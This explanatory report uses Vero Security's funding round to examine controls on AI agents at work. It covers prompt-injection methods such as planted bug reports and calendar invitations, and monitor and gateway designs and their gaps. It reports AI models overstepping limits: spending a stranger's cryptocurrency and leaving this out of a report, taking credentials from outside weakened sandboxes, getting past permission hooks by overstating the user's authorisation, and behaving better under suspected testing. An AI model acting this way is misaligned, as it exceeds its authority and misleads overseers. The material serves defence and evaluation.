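# Vero Security's $11 million seed round and the policing of AI agents at work

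## The funding round and the problem Vero wants to solve

Vero Security is a young company in New York and Tel Aviv that sells software for controlling the AI tools its customers' employees use. On 18 November 2026 it announced an $11 million seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares to investors). TLV Partners, an Israeli venture capital firm, led the round, and GTM Capital, Maple Capital and some angel investors (individuals who invest their own money) joined it, according to *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work* (Stanciuc, 2026).

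Vero plans to use the money to expand what its product does, cover more AI systems, and build up its sales operation in the United States, according to *Vero Security Raises $11 Million in Seed Funding Led by TLV Partners* (Chaturvedi, 2026), an item on a site that collects funding news. The plan is not very specific, as is usual for such plans.

Vero's product finds the AI tools and agents in use at a company and blocks actions that break the company's rules. Elad Tessler, Vero's co-founder and chief executive, pitches it to chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of security at their companies. He said CISOs have "seen enough dashboards and tables" that list problems their teams must then fix. The strength of his pitch depends on what AI agents do inside a company, how they cause harm, and how much of that harm older security methods already prevent.

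### A coding agent at work

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software as well as writing answers. For example, if a web shop's checkout page fails for customers who pay in euros, a chatbot will suggest possible causes, while a coding agent will search the shop's code, change it, test the change and submit it for approval.

Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to find out why euro payments fail, fix the problem, and open a pull request. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.) The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file by itself. Instead it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names another program and what it should do, such as search the code for the word "currency". Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the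 results to the text the model is working from. The model processes the longer text and produces another tool call to open one of the files, then others to change a line and run the tests. The loop may repeat dozens of times, whether or not the developer is watching. At the end, the agent opens the pull request and writes a short summary of what it did.

Several of those calls need a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder into a system. The agent needs one to fetch code from the repository where the company stores it, and another to query the developers' test database. A valid key generally works for anyone who presents it, whether that is the developer, the agent or a thief.

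AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes real coding agents in much the same terms. Tools such as Claude Code and AWS's own Kiro turn plain-language requests into new features, tests and rewritten code, and a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. Agents also reach well beyond the code. Through standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other programs, they query databases and alter the servers and networks that a company's products run on. AWS's complaint is that they do all this at machine speed "with no understanding of your organization's risk". AWS sells a coding agent, which makes the warning somewhat more credible than the same words from a startup with a cure to sell. (It sells security services too, so the point only goes so far.)

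One agent that fixes one bug is easy enough to supervise. But a large enterprise can have hundreds of automated AI workflows, according to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Identity launches Ceros AI agent security platform* (2026), and it becomes difficult to trace a suspicious file change back to the agent that made it. Products like Vero's therefore start by finding the agents, because a security team cannot set sensible limits on software it doesn't know colleagues are running.

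### How agents cause harm

The most obvious danger is giving an agent too much access. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs. To fix the euro bug, the agent needs to read and change the checkout code and use the test database. It does not need the live database, which holds real customers' orders, or the key to the shop's account with its payment company.

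In practice, the easy way to run an agent is under the developer's own login, which lets it reach everything the developer can. Agents use human identities often enough that one startup in CTech's *Full list of Israeli high-tech funding rounds in 2026* (2026) is building a business on telling the two apart. Its entry suggests that investors think customers have this problem, though it doesn't measure how common the practice is.

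Giving an agent more access than it needs can do damage even when the model works as its makers intended. While searching for "currency", the agent may open a settings file where somebody left the live payment key. The key is then part of the text the model is working from, and it may later appear in a log, or in the pull request, where anyone with access to the repository can see it. Stanciuc gives a similar example of what Vero's product can prevent, in which a coding agent reads keys it doesn't need.

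An agent with sensible access can still be misled by what it reads. A model receives its instructions and its reading material as one run of text, and it has no fully reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from everything else. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by planting instructions in material that an agent will read. In the web shop, a supposed customer might submit a bug report whose last paragraph tells any AI agent to paste the settings file into its reply. The developer might pass the report to the agent without reading that far.

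Miggo Security, which also sells protection for AI agents, demonstrated the method with a calendar invitation. Its researchers worked on the links between Google's Gemini AI model and other applications. They showed that the text of an invitation could influence the AI's later behavior because the system trusted it as context. A calendar is a good place to try this because outsiders can often add to it just by sending an invitation. Miggo's work shows that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone tries it on a real company, and Miggo has an interest in people worrying about it.

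Sometimes an agent misbehaves without anyone misleading it. SecurityWeek reported that an OpenAI model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Similarly, an agent at the web shop might find that its credential for the test database has expired. It then takes a colleague's password from a shared folder, logs in, runs the tests, and writes in its summary that all tests pass. Each step makes sense as a way to solve the problem, but a human contractor who did the same would have to justify it.

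The omission from the report matters as much as the spending. A developer will naturally check an agent's work by reading its summary, and won't catch an awkward step that the summary leaves out. Anyone who wants to know what an agent did has to look at its tool calls.

### Why least privilege does not finish the job

Least privilege is old, well understood and often cheap, and it reduces all of these dangers. An agent that never had the payment key cannot leak it, even if someone plants text instructing it to. WitnessAI's *What is AI runtime security?* (2026) explains the field with the example of an agent that has production credentials, which open a company's live systems, and acts on a manipulated instruction. Removing either the credentials or the manipulated instruction would reduce the harm considerably. So a company worried about its agents should probably cut their access before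 it buys anything.

An agent needs some access to be useful, and it can do harm within that access. For example, an agent with permission to rewrite the checkout code can write a security hole into it. Permissions also apply to accounts and systems regardless of purpose, so the same account can open the same file for a good reason or a bad one. Companies like agents partly because nobody has to spell out the steps in advance, but that also makes it hard to list exactly what access the agent will need. If the list is too short, the agent keeps stopping to ask. Developers get tired of this and widen its access, which again increases the harm it can do.

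Vero and its competitors want to fill this gap. A policy is a rule a company sets in words, such as "coding agents may not read production keys". A control is a technical setting or check that enforces a policy in one particular system. One policy can need many controls, because the code repository has its own permission settings, each coding tool has others, and suppliers keep changing them. Vero says, in a figure Chaturvedi passes on, that it turned one customer's policy on agents' access to code repositories into more than 15 controls. It does not name the customer. Still, it is easy to believe that the tedious part of the work is translating the rule into controls and keeping them up to date.

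Some controls are fixed settings that someone chooses once. Runtime enforcement instead checks an agent's prompts and actions as it works and blocks those that break policy. WitnessAI, which also sells such software, argues for it mainly on grounds of speed. A response follows a prompt within seconds, so an audit weeks later comes too late, and a review before deployment cannot cover what employees will type afterwards. That seems right up to a point. An audit cannot take back a key that has already leaked, but it can still show who did what and help prevent a repeat.

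A check that blocks actions will sometimes make one of two errors. A false alarm blocks an action that the policy permits, such as reading the test key the agent needs for the euro bug. The task then stalls, and the developer looks for a way around the check. A miss lets through a forbidden action, such as reading the live payment key. Stricter settings tend to reduce misses but cause more false alarms, so a buyer needs both rates to judge a product. A large count of blocked actions is not enough, because some of those blocks may be mistakes. Neither Stanciuc nor Chaturvedi gives either rate for Vero.

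### Whether agents need a new kind of security product

Vero's lead investor, TLV Partners, has argued publicly that companies will need security tools designed for agents from the ground up. It made the argument in *From Elite Research to Agentic Defense*, which explained why it had led the seed round of Cyata, another startup in AI agent security. The firm divides existing security tools into two broad kinds, those that protect employees and those that protect applications and data, and argues that agents fit neither category. In its view, agents do work like an employee's, but much faster, with different patterns of decision and more frequent mistakes. They also differ from ordinary applications, whose behavior engineers build layer by layer, because most of what an agent does comes from the underlying model.

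The description of agents is fair, but the conclusion is less certain, and the claim about more frequent mistakes comes without figures. Beyond Identity, the company in SiliconANGLE's story, has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its main product manages employees' access to applications, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login or refusing logins from insecure devices. Its new platform extends those controls to AI agents. If that works well, a kind of tool that companies already own can handle a good part of the problem.

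Each side is probably right about a different part of the problem. Excess access is largely a question of identity, and a company that manages identities can handle it by treating an agent as one more account with narrow permissions. Prompt injection and overstepping are harder to handle this way, because the agent may be using its own account and permissions it properly holds. Someone or something then has to judge the action itself. The more a company is concerned with these problems rather than excess access, the stronger the case for a specialist like Vero.

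### What is known about the company

Tessler and Daniel Meirov, the chief technology officer, founded Vero in 2025. They had worked together in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, according to Chaturvedi. Meirov later held research, development and product roles at Sightfull. Tessler led product at Astrix Security, which Cisco bought in 2026. His job there is the most relevant experience because it put him in charge of what a security company built and sold.

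Alongside the funding, Vero launched a free online course and community for people who work on AI security, at AISecurityEngineering.org. It offers workshops, reading and a track toward a professional qualification, and the company says it contains no sales material. Vero thinks these people need training because of a survey in which most large companies had added AI security to somebody's existing job. The course may well be useful to them. Even without sales material, it also puts Vero's name and its idea of what the job consists of in front of the people who will advise their employers on what to buy.

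Vero's most important claim is that several Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest American companies by revenue as ranked by *Fortune* magazine, already use its product. Stanciuc and Chaturvedi both attribute this claim to the company, and neither names or quotes a customer. "Use" could mean a paid contract across a whole workforce or a free trial with one team of developers, and startups at this stage often have some of each.

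Startupim's startup directory entry *Vero Security* still listed the company as in stealth (operating without publicity) on 18 June 2026, with a product in research and development and one to ten employees. Five months later, Vero was claiming several of the largest companies in America as users. The two accounts are easy to reconcile. Companies in stealth tell directories very little, and Startupim notes that it lacks the data for a full profile. Large firms also try early products from tiny suppliers, sometimes in return for a say in the design. But if the entry was even roughly right in June, those deployments are likely to be recent, and a small team is supporting them.

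The same Startupim entry records a funding round in July 2025, the month it gives for Vero's founding. It lists TLV Partners as an investor but gives no amount. That money may be the first part of the $11 million announced now, or it may be an earlier, additional investment. If it is part of the $11 million, Vero has had some of that total for more than a year and may already have spent some of it.

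The investors' backing shows that experienced people thought well of the founders, but it doesn't show whether the software blocks the right actions. TLV Partners has invested in young Israeli companies since 2015 and manages more than $1 billion, according to Startupim's *TLV Partners*. Several of its earlier security companies have been sold, including Neosec to Akamai and Laminar to Rubrik. TLV Partners' *Support you can count on* describes the firm's checks before investing as "quick, yet thorough" and focused on getting to know the team and the idea, and a company in its first month has little else to examine.

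TLV Partners' post on Cyata is dated 31 July 2025, the same month that, according to Startupim, the firm invested in Vero. A firm that backs two startups in one field at about the same time is betting on the field at least as much as on either company. Maple Capital's investment shouldn't be counted as a wholly separate judgment, because Maple and TLV Partners also led a $9 million seed round with Redpoint for the security startup Dux, according to Ynetnews' *Dux raises $9 million to tackle AI-driven cyber threats*. Investors who have worked together tend to hear about the same deals and trust each other's judgment of them.

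Press coverage adds little independent checking. CTech, an Israeli technology news outlet, also listed the round under 18 November and described Vero as "building a platform" that translates policies into controls and enforces them as systems change, so there is no real doubt that the round took place. Startupim's record, which predates the announcement, gives some support for the founding year and the lead investor. Vero is the only source of information on its customers, the 15 controls and the product's performance. Neither Stanciuc nor Chaturvedi gives a valuation, which would show how much of the company the investors got for their $11 million, or any revenue, which would help to separate paying customers from trials.

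## How software checks what an AI agent does

Chaturvedi says Vero's product finds the AI applications and agents a company uses, translates the security team's policies into controls, checks what agents do while they work, and updates the controls when AI suppliers change their products. The checking part, which Vero calls its AI Runtime Governor, examines "supported" prompts, tool calls and agent actions, so how much it checks depends on what counts as supported.

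Neither Chaturvedi nor Stanciuc explains how the software does this internally. But dozens of startups sell something similar, and many describe their methods in the *Startup Showcase Registry*, a catalog kept by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The companies supply their own entries, so the descriptions are advertisements. Vero's product may work differently from any of those listed, but the registry is still a good guide to the available methods.

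### Finding the agents

The AI tools a company bought are the easiest to find because they appear in its purchasing records. TrustedSec's *Inheriting the Receipts* points out that others arrive by routes nobody reviews. The IT department rarely notices AI assistants that run as browser extensions. Plug-ins for code editors reach laptops through personal accounts and package managers, which download and install other software.

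Harmonic Security says in its Cloud Security Alliance entry that its customers routinely discover 200 to 600 AI applications, most of which IT has never reviewed. The tools Harmonic covers include Canva and Google Translate, so probably many of these applications are websites with an AI feature and far fewer are agents that can make changes.

Discovery software looks for traces that agents leave. Astrix Security, where Tessler used to lead product, connects to AI platforms, recognizes the accounts and keys that agents use, and takes data from security software already on employees' computers. Each of these methods has gaps, and an agent running on a personal laptop under a personal account may leave no trace until it logs in to a company system.

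### Where a check can sit

Telling an agent not to read keys doesn't work reliably, because planted text can contradict the instruction. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software-monitoring company Coralogix, told Zorz (2026) in *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that guardrails therefore have to sit outside the model, between the agent and the actions it tries to take.

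That still leaves at least six places to check what an agent does. Suppose the web shop's coding agent copies the live payment key from a settings file on the developer's laptop into a pull request. Each place gives a different view of this mistake.

**The employee's computer.** A program on the laptop can monitor which files the agent opens and which commands it runs, so it can block the agent from opening the settings file before the key reaches the model. HOL Guard, one such program in the Cloud Security Alliance registry, responds to each proposed action with "allow", "block" or "ask". Companies already run security software on their laptops, but the startup Bloom Security argues that this software was built to catch malware, according to *Bloom Security lands $20 million seed* (Adebayo, 2026). A coding agent is legitimate software that opens files its user is allowed to open. The main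 gap in laptop checks is that they miss agents running on a supplier's servers.

A browser extension can read what an employee types, pastes or uploads to an AI website, and can block it or remove the sensitive part. It would catch a developer pasting the settings file into a chatbot. The coding agent in the example works outside the browser, so the extension would miss everything the agent did.

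**The network.** A company can pass its traffic through a checkpoint that controls which services an agent may contact. The checkpoint would not detect the agent opening a local file. It could detect the key being sent to the model's supplier or the code repository, but only by decrypting the traffic. SurePath AI inspects prompts and responses at such a checkpoint. Mayagentic, also in the Cloud Security Alliance registry, leaves traffic encrypted and identifies which agent opened each connection. When a dozen agents share one machine, a company can then cut off the one that misbehaves without stopping the others. But Mayagentic can't detect a key inside a message to a permitted destination.

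**A gateway between agent and tools** depends on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. A program that agents can use through MCP runs an MCP server, which provides a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description, and a definition of its inputs. The agent adds this list to the text its model is working from. When the model writes a tool call, the agent sends the tool's name and inputs to the server in a standard format, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

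Because the format is standard, a gateway in the middle can read requests from different agents. It can permit "read file" for the checkout repository and refuse it for others, and it can search the results for planted instructions before the model receives them. Ultra Security sells such a gateway. But coding agents usually open local files and run commands with built-in tools that don't use MCP, so the gateway would not detect the agent opening the settings file. It would detect the pull request only if the agent used an MCP tool to create it.

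**Inside the agent.** Some agent makers provide hooks, which are points where the agent pauses and runs an outside program before it acts. The program receives the proposed tool call and can refuse it. A hook can cover both built-in tools and MCP tools, so it probably offers the best view of what the agent is trying to do. But it checks only the command, and a permitted command can do a great deal once it starts. For example, a command to run tests may launch a script that opens any file on the laptop. Checks in the core of the operating system can catch these later actions. Sober Agentic Infrastructure's entry with the Cloud Security Alliance describes one that pauses each attempt to open a file or make a network connection until the attempt is allowed or refused.

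**The target system's permissions** can block a request to a code repository, database or cloud account. Native, another company in the registry, turns a customer's rules into the permission settings that cloud suppliers already enforce. These settings apply to every agent, even one that nobody has discovered. They can't assess the purpose of a permitted request, or distinguish an agent from a developer who uses the same login. They also can't stop someone stealing a key from a file on a laptop, although they can limit what the thief could do with it.

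### Why coverage depends on other companies

A startup like Vero doesn't make the coding agents, browsers or code repositories, so it can block a tool call only if the agent's maker provides a hook or the call passes through something the startup's customer controls. That is probably the reason for the word "supported". Kontext, a competitor in the Cloud Security Alliance registry, also uses the word and lists Claude Code, Codex and Cowork as its supported products. Dwaar.ai says explicitly that its coverage depends on "the connected platform and configured control points".

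Support can also be partial. An interface may let outside software record an action but not stop it, or may cover file reads but not a new feature for controlling a browser. Actions taken through the new feature may then bypass existing checks entirely. The product therefore needs the updates Vero promises to make as suppliers add capabilities. Neither Chaturvedi nor Stanciuc says how long an update takes. Until it arrives, the customer must either forbid the new feature or let it run unchecked.

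A common interface would reduce the problem. OWASP, a community best known for its lists of software security risks, launched an Agent Control Standard in September 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The standard can help Vero's customers only if the makers of their agents adopt it.

Buyers should also ask what happens when the check breaks. If the agent carries on, anyone who can crash the check can get past it, but if the agent stops, a fault at the security supplier halts the developers' work. PowerQuant's product for automated workflows stops when it can't complete its spending check, according to its Cloud Security Alliance entry. Stopping seems right for spending money or reading live keys, but many companies would accept more risk when an agent is searching old code.

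### Turning a policy into controls

To enforce a policy such as "coding agents may read only the repositories their task needs, and no keys", someone has to work out which systems hold code or keys, which settings each system offers, and how agents reach it. The following example shows how the web shop might do this, and doesn't describe Vero's controls.

| Where | Control | Set up |
|---|---|---|
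| Code repository service | Give agents' accounts access to the checkout repository only | Once |
| Code repository service | Reject changes that contain text shaped like a key | Once |
| Key store | Refuse agents' accounts access to live keys | Once |
| Network | Let agents contact only approved services | Once |
| Agent's login | Use the agent's own account, not the developer's | For each coding agent |
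| Agent's file settings | Block files that usually hold keys | For each coding agent |
| Agent's hook | Check commands for attempts to print keys | For each coding agent |
| Agent's connections | Allow MCP servers only through the company's gateway | For each coding agent |

If the shop's developers use three coding agents, there are 16 controls, four shared and four for each agent. So Vero's report that one customer's repository policy became more than 15 controls is plausible. The number of controls is a poor measure of how well they work. One narrow repository permission may prevent more harm than ten filters, and a customer with more coding tools will have more controls whether or not it is safer. Chaturvedi doesn't say which systems the controls covered or how much of the work Vero's software did without human help.

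The exercise also exposes problems in the policy. Taken literally, "no keys" would stop the agent from even fetching the code, which requires a credential. The shop presumably means no keys except those it issues to the agent. Altrace, listed in the Cloud Security Alliance registry, handles this by giving agents stand-in keys so that they never hold the real ones.

The word "need" is harder, because the table replaces "the repositories their task needs" with a fixed list of one repository, which will be wrong as soon as a fix involves shared payment code. The developer then asks for an exception, and somebody has to remember to remove it. Even copying the permitted repository can break the policy, because the copy usually includes the repository's history, which may still contain a key that somebody deleted last year.

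Several companies now use software to translate written policies into code. LangGuard turns them into Rego, a programming language for such rules. Its example is a rule that an agent may use the payments system but may not approve a large payment it started. Virtue AI's product likewise lets teams define policies in everyday language without relying on engineers, according to Computer Weekly's *Virtue AI PolicyGuard stacks custom AI guardrails with compliance frameworks*. This should save time, but a mistake in translation will affect every later check, and a security team that can't read the code may not notice.

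Trial runs catch some of these mistakes. According to their entries with the Cloud Security Alliance, Native can compare a proposed policy with past activity to show what it would have blocked, and Keter Labs offers a "shadow mode" that watches agents without interfering. Both methods are good at revealing false alarms but much worse at revealing misses, because ordinary activity contains few forbidden actions. To find misses, someone has to attempt forbidden actions deliberately.

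### Fixed rules and AI judges

The software also needs a way to decide whether an action breaks the policy. A fixed rule checks the action against a condition written in advance, such as "refuse any request to open this file". It gives the same answer every time, an auditor can read it, and it is hard to manipulate. ThirdKey AI, which is listed in the Cloud Security Alliance registry, gives its rules only structured facts about a proposed action, so persuasive text from an attacker never reaches the rules.

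A rule covers only what its author foresaw. If a rule blocks commands that contain the settings file's name, the agent may write a short script that opens every file in the folder, including that one. It may do this without trying to evade the rule, since this is a normal way to search code. Rules are also poor at detecting the purpose of an action. Harmonic gives the example of a pattern that can match text shaped like a social security number but can't detect whether an agent is about to obey an instruction planted in a customer's email.

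An AI judge is a second model that reads the task, the agent's recent steps and the proposed action, then decides whether the action fits. It might flag that a payment key has nothing to do with a currency bug, even if nobody wrote a rule about that file. But it can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict, and its answer may change with the wording. Worse, it may read the same planted text that misled the agent and be misled too.

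Keter Labs, which sells fixed checks, also says that AI judges are slow, taking more than 800 milliseconds per call, compared with less than one millisecond for its own product. Over 50 tool calls, the delay would total about 40 seconds, which would annoy someone waiting but hardly matter for an unattended task. Straiker, which uses machine learning in its checks, reports a typical delay of 127 milliseconds in the same Cloud Security Alliance registry. The danger of manipulation is a better reason to distrust AI judges than their speed.

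Sequences of actions are difficult for both methods. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email the records to a stranger. Pillar Security follows sensitive data from where the agent reads it to where the agent tries to send it, and blocks transfers the policy doesn't allow. The agent's language model can reword the data, which makes it harder to follow. A cautious system would have to treat everything the agent writes after reading the records as sensitive, which would cause many false alarms.

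The sensible design is probably to use rules for actions that are never acceptable and a judge for the rest, with the judge able to add a refusal but never overturn one. Kontext's design is close to this, with rules that provide the guarantee and a separate risk signal that helps with uncertain cases. Neither Chaturvedi nor Stanciuc says which method Vero uses. But Vero checks prompts as well as actions, and fixed patterns capture little of the meaning of what people write. Its product may well include a model, which would make measured error rates even more important.

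### What an action check leaves alone

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is a useful test of how much these products can cover. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners helped write it, according to OWASP (2025). The table takes its risks from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) and from the short definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The last column is this report's judgment, not OWASP's, and is based on how the checks work.

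| Risk | What goes wrong | What checking actions can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent | Block forbidden results, though the agent stays misled |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | A lot, if the policy describes the harm |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses leaked or excessive access | A lot, though narrower permissions do more |
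| Supply chain | An added tool or component is compromised | Little, if the component runs its own code |
| Unexpected code execution | Text turns into running code | Stop the command, but not always what it does once started |
| Memory poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory | Catch forbidden actions that follow |
| Insecure messages between agents | One agent trusts another's forged message | Little, unless the messages pass through a gateway |
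| Cascading failures | One error spreads through automated steps | Little, when every step is permitted |
| Exploiting human trust | A convincing explanation wins a person's approval | Very little |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or pursues its own course | Block forbidden actions and keep a separate record |

Sellers tend to claim broader coverage. In its entry with the Cloud Security Alliance, ClawSecure claims to cover all ten risks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches the company's own product features to several of them, pairing discovery with supply-chain risk and monitoring with tool misuse and privilege abuse. A feature that relates to a risk may still leave most of it in place.

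Agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. A malicious skill may send data out through its own program, without a tool call for security software to check. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AIR Security tries to catch the problem earlier by examining skills, plug-ins and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. Permiso Security argues that reading a skill isn't enough, because its author can make it look harmless, so the company runs it in an isolated test system instead. Discovery software like Vero's can at least list the add-ons a company has, if it looks for them.

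Other risks call for better-designed agents. To guard against goal hijacking, *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) recommends separating the agent's instructions from all outside data and treating retrieved text as untrusted. Much of that work falls to whoever builds the agent, and a customer who bought it may have little say. Human approval needs care too, because developers who are asked for permission too often will learn to click yes, which makes them more likely to approve a convincing but mistaken request.

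Even so, action checks address a problem that OWASP's contributors take increasingly seriously. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third in a separate 2026 list for applications built on language models. The term covers software with more power to act than it should have. OWASP's guide for builders and defenders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, treats protection during a run as one layer alongside access controls, supply-chain security and testing. A company that bought Vero's product and neglected the other layers would still have large gaps in its security.

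### Employees' privacy

Software has to read a prompt to check it. Employees type a lot into AI tools that they wouldn't put in a company document, such as a question about a medical appointment or a draft complaint about their manager. Software that checks only for leaked keys may still process all of this, and may store it.

The records can serve purposes beyond security. According to its entry with the Cloud Security Alliance, SurePath AI records who used AI, how they used it, and what actions followed. *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents* (Orbach, 2026) reports that Dante Security connects agents' activity to the employees responsible for them. Investigators need this link after a leak, but a manager could also use it to see who relies on AI most or who was working at a given time.

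The law limits this more strictly in Europe than in the United States. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a legal ground for collecting such data, to tell employees what it collects and why, and to collect no more than it needs for that purpose. Consent is rarely a sufficient ground, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of a man whose employer had read private messages on his work account. It held that national courts should ask whether the employer gave warning, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method was available. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

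American federal law generally lets employers monitor their own systems if employees consent, and often if there is an ordinary business reason. Some states add requirements. Since 2022, New York, where Vero has one of its two bases, has required private employers that monitor email, internet use or phone calls to notify new employees in writing.

Defenders of monitoring reply that work accounts are for work, and that many employers already scan email for leaks. This is a fair argument for some checking but a weaker one for keeping every prompt, because a company can block a prompt that contains a key and record only that it did so. A full archive is also a security risk, because it gathers in one place the secrets that employees should not have typed.

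Some sellers in the Cloud Security Alliance registry offer technical ways to protect privacy. HOL Guard makes its decisions on the developer's own machine. Execlave removes personal details before it stores anything, unless the customer changes the setting. Marquor doesn't inspect prompts or business data at all when it decides whether an agent may act. That protects privacy well, but a check that never reads content can't detect a payment key in a permitted message, so a company has to read more of its employees' writing to catch more harm.

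Neither Chaturvedi nor Stanciuc says whether Vero stores the prompts it checks, how long it keeps them, or whether they leave the customer's systems. A European customer would need to know this before it could lawfully use the product.

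## Controlled tests of limits on AI agents

In the coverage of Vero's funding round, Stanciuc and Chaturvedi describe what the software does, but neither reports a test of it by Vero or anyone else. Researchers have tested the general method with other agents and other checks. Their results give a rough idea of how well AI agents can be policed, though Vero's product may do better or worse.

A useful test measures both the harm a check prevents and the useful work it disrupts. A program that refused every tool call would prevent nearly all the harm, but it would block so much useful work that nobody would keep using it.

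### How often agents overstep

Companies often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have unexpected holes. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what its models do when they find one. The test, Siren, gives a model a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened, with something outside it that would help the model finish. In the web shop, such a scenario might give the agent an expired password for the test database and leave a colleague's working password in a folder that the sandbox should have hidden.

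Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in between a fifth and a third of these scenarios, but they went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models did. An agent that looks inside an open folder outside the sandbox has done less than one that takes a password and logs in. This difference probably explains why another set of Anthropic's figures, which may well come from Siren too, looks so much better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

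The drop from 39% to 3.1% happened between June and November 2026. If it carries over to ordinary work, a new model could reduce some kinds of harm more than any security product would. But customers can't count on each release behaving better than the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which came out between those dates, rated that model slightly worse than the earlier Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall, though better than Mythos 5.

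The 3.1% figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate a company would see. The researchers built the scenarios to be tempting, and most office tasks don't have a stray password nearby. Anthropic also made both the models and the test. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the same improvement but relies on Anthropic's account, so the two news stories are effectively one source. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave less well in ordinary use, and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

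A government test of Mythos 5 produced a high rate of out-of-scope actions in a very different setting. The UK AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The task was itself a hacking exercise, so the model had much more reason to break into systems than an agent fixing a checkout page would. The testers had also switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

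Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1 comes closer to office conditions. Monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. All this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single stretches of model output), and the model was always trying to finish the user's task.

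That rate is far lower than the others, but it counts only the cases that the monitoring caught. At a million completions a day, even a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases a day, and some of them would involve an agent getting around the kind of check that a security company sells.

O’Rahilly and Kaviani also tested ways to keep agents inside. One was to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model. Another was to give the model tools for viewing and reporting holes in the sandbox, so that it had something permitted to do when it found one. They used Siren to tune a further measure called auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run in many of Anthropic's products. Simple measures of this sort cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. For a model that reached outside in a third of scenarios, a cut that large would leave a little over 1%. ("Up to" means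 that this was the best result, and other combinations did less.)

Describing the rules helps because Siren offers the model a shortcut, and a model that would take it out of carelessness can respond to a clear rule. Companies should try this before they buy anything, because a paragraph of instructions costs almost nothing. Instructions will do much less against an outsider who plants text for the agent to read, and they can't protect the agent from such an attack on their own.

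### Stopping planted instructions

The standard test for attacks of that kind is *AgentDojo*, published in 2024 by Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues. It gives an agent 97 everyday tasks in simulated versions of an office suite, a workplace chat system, a travel agency and a bank. The researchers plant instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file with the bill also contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. Combining the tasks with various attackers' goals gives 629 cases. Ordinary code checks the simulated bank account afterwards, so the researchers don't have to rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

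AgentDojo measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, completed about 69% of the tasks without an attack. When it had no defense, the main attack succeeded roughly half the time.

A detector that scanned each tool result for planted instructions, and stopped the agent when it found any, cut the attack success rate to about 8%. It also cut task completion to about 41% when there was no attack, mostly because of false alarms. That is a serious drawback for a company whose agents mostly read harmless material. Repeating the user's request after each tool result raised task completion to about 85%, but attacks still succeeded about 28% of the time.

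The best simple defense was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model chooses which tools the user's task needs, and the software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarize a bank statement then can't send money, even if the statement contains instructions to do so. The share of attacks that succeeded fell to about 7%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The filter applies the principle of least privilege to each task. It fails when an attack needs only the tools that the user's task needs, which was true in 17% of the test cases, and it is hard to use when nobody can predict which tools a task will need.

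*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which goes further by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. Suppose a developer at the web shop asks an agent to summarize a customer's bug report and email the summary to Dana, a colleague. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. A planning model receives only the developer's request, never the bug report. It writes a short program that fetches the report, gets a summary, finds Dana's address in the staff directory and sends the email.
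2. A reading model receives the report and writes the summary. It has no tools, so planted text can spoil the summary but can't make the model send anything.
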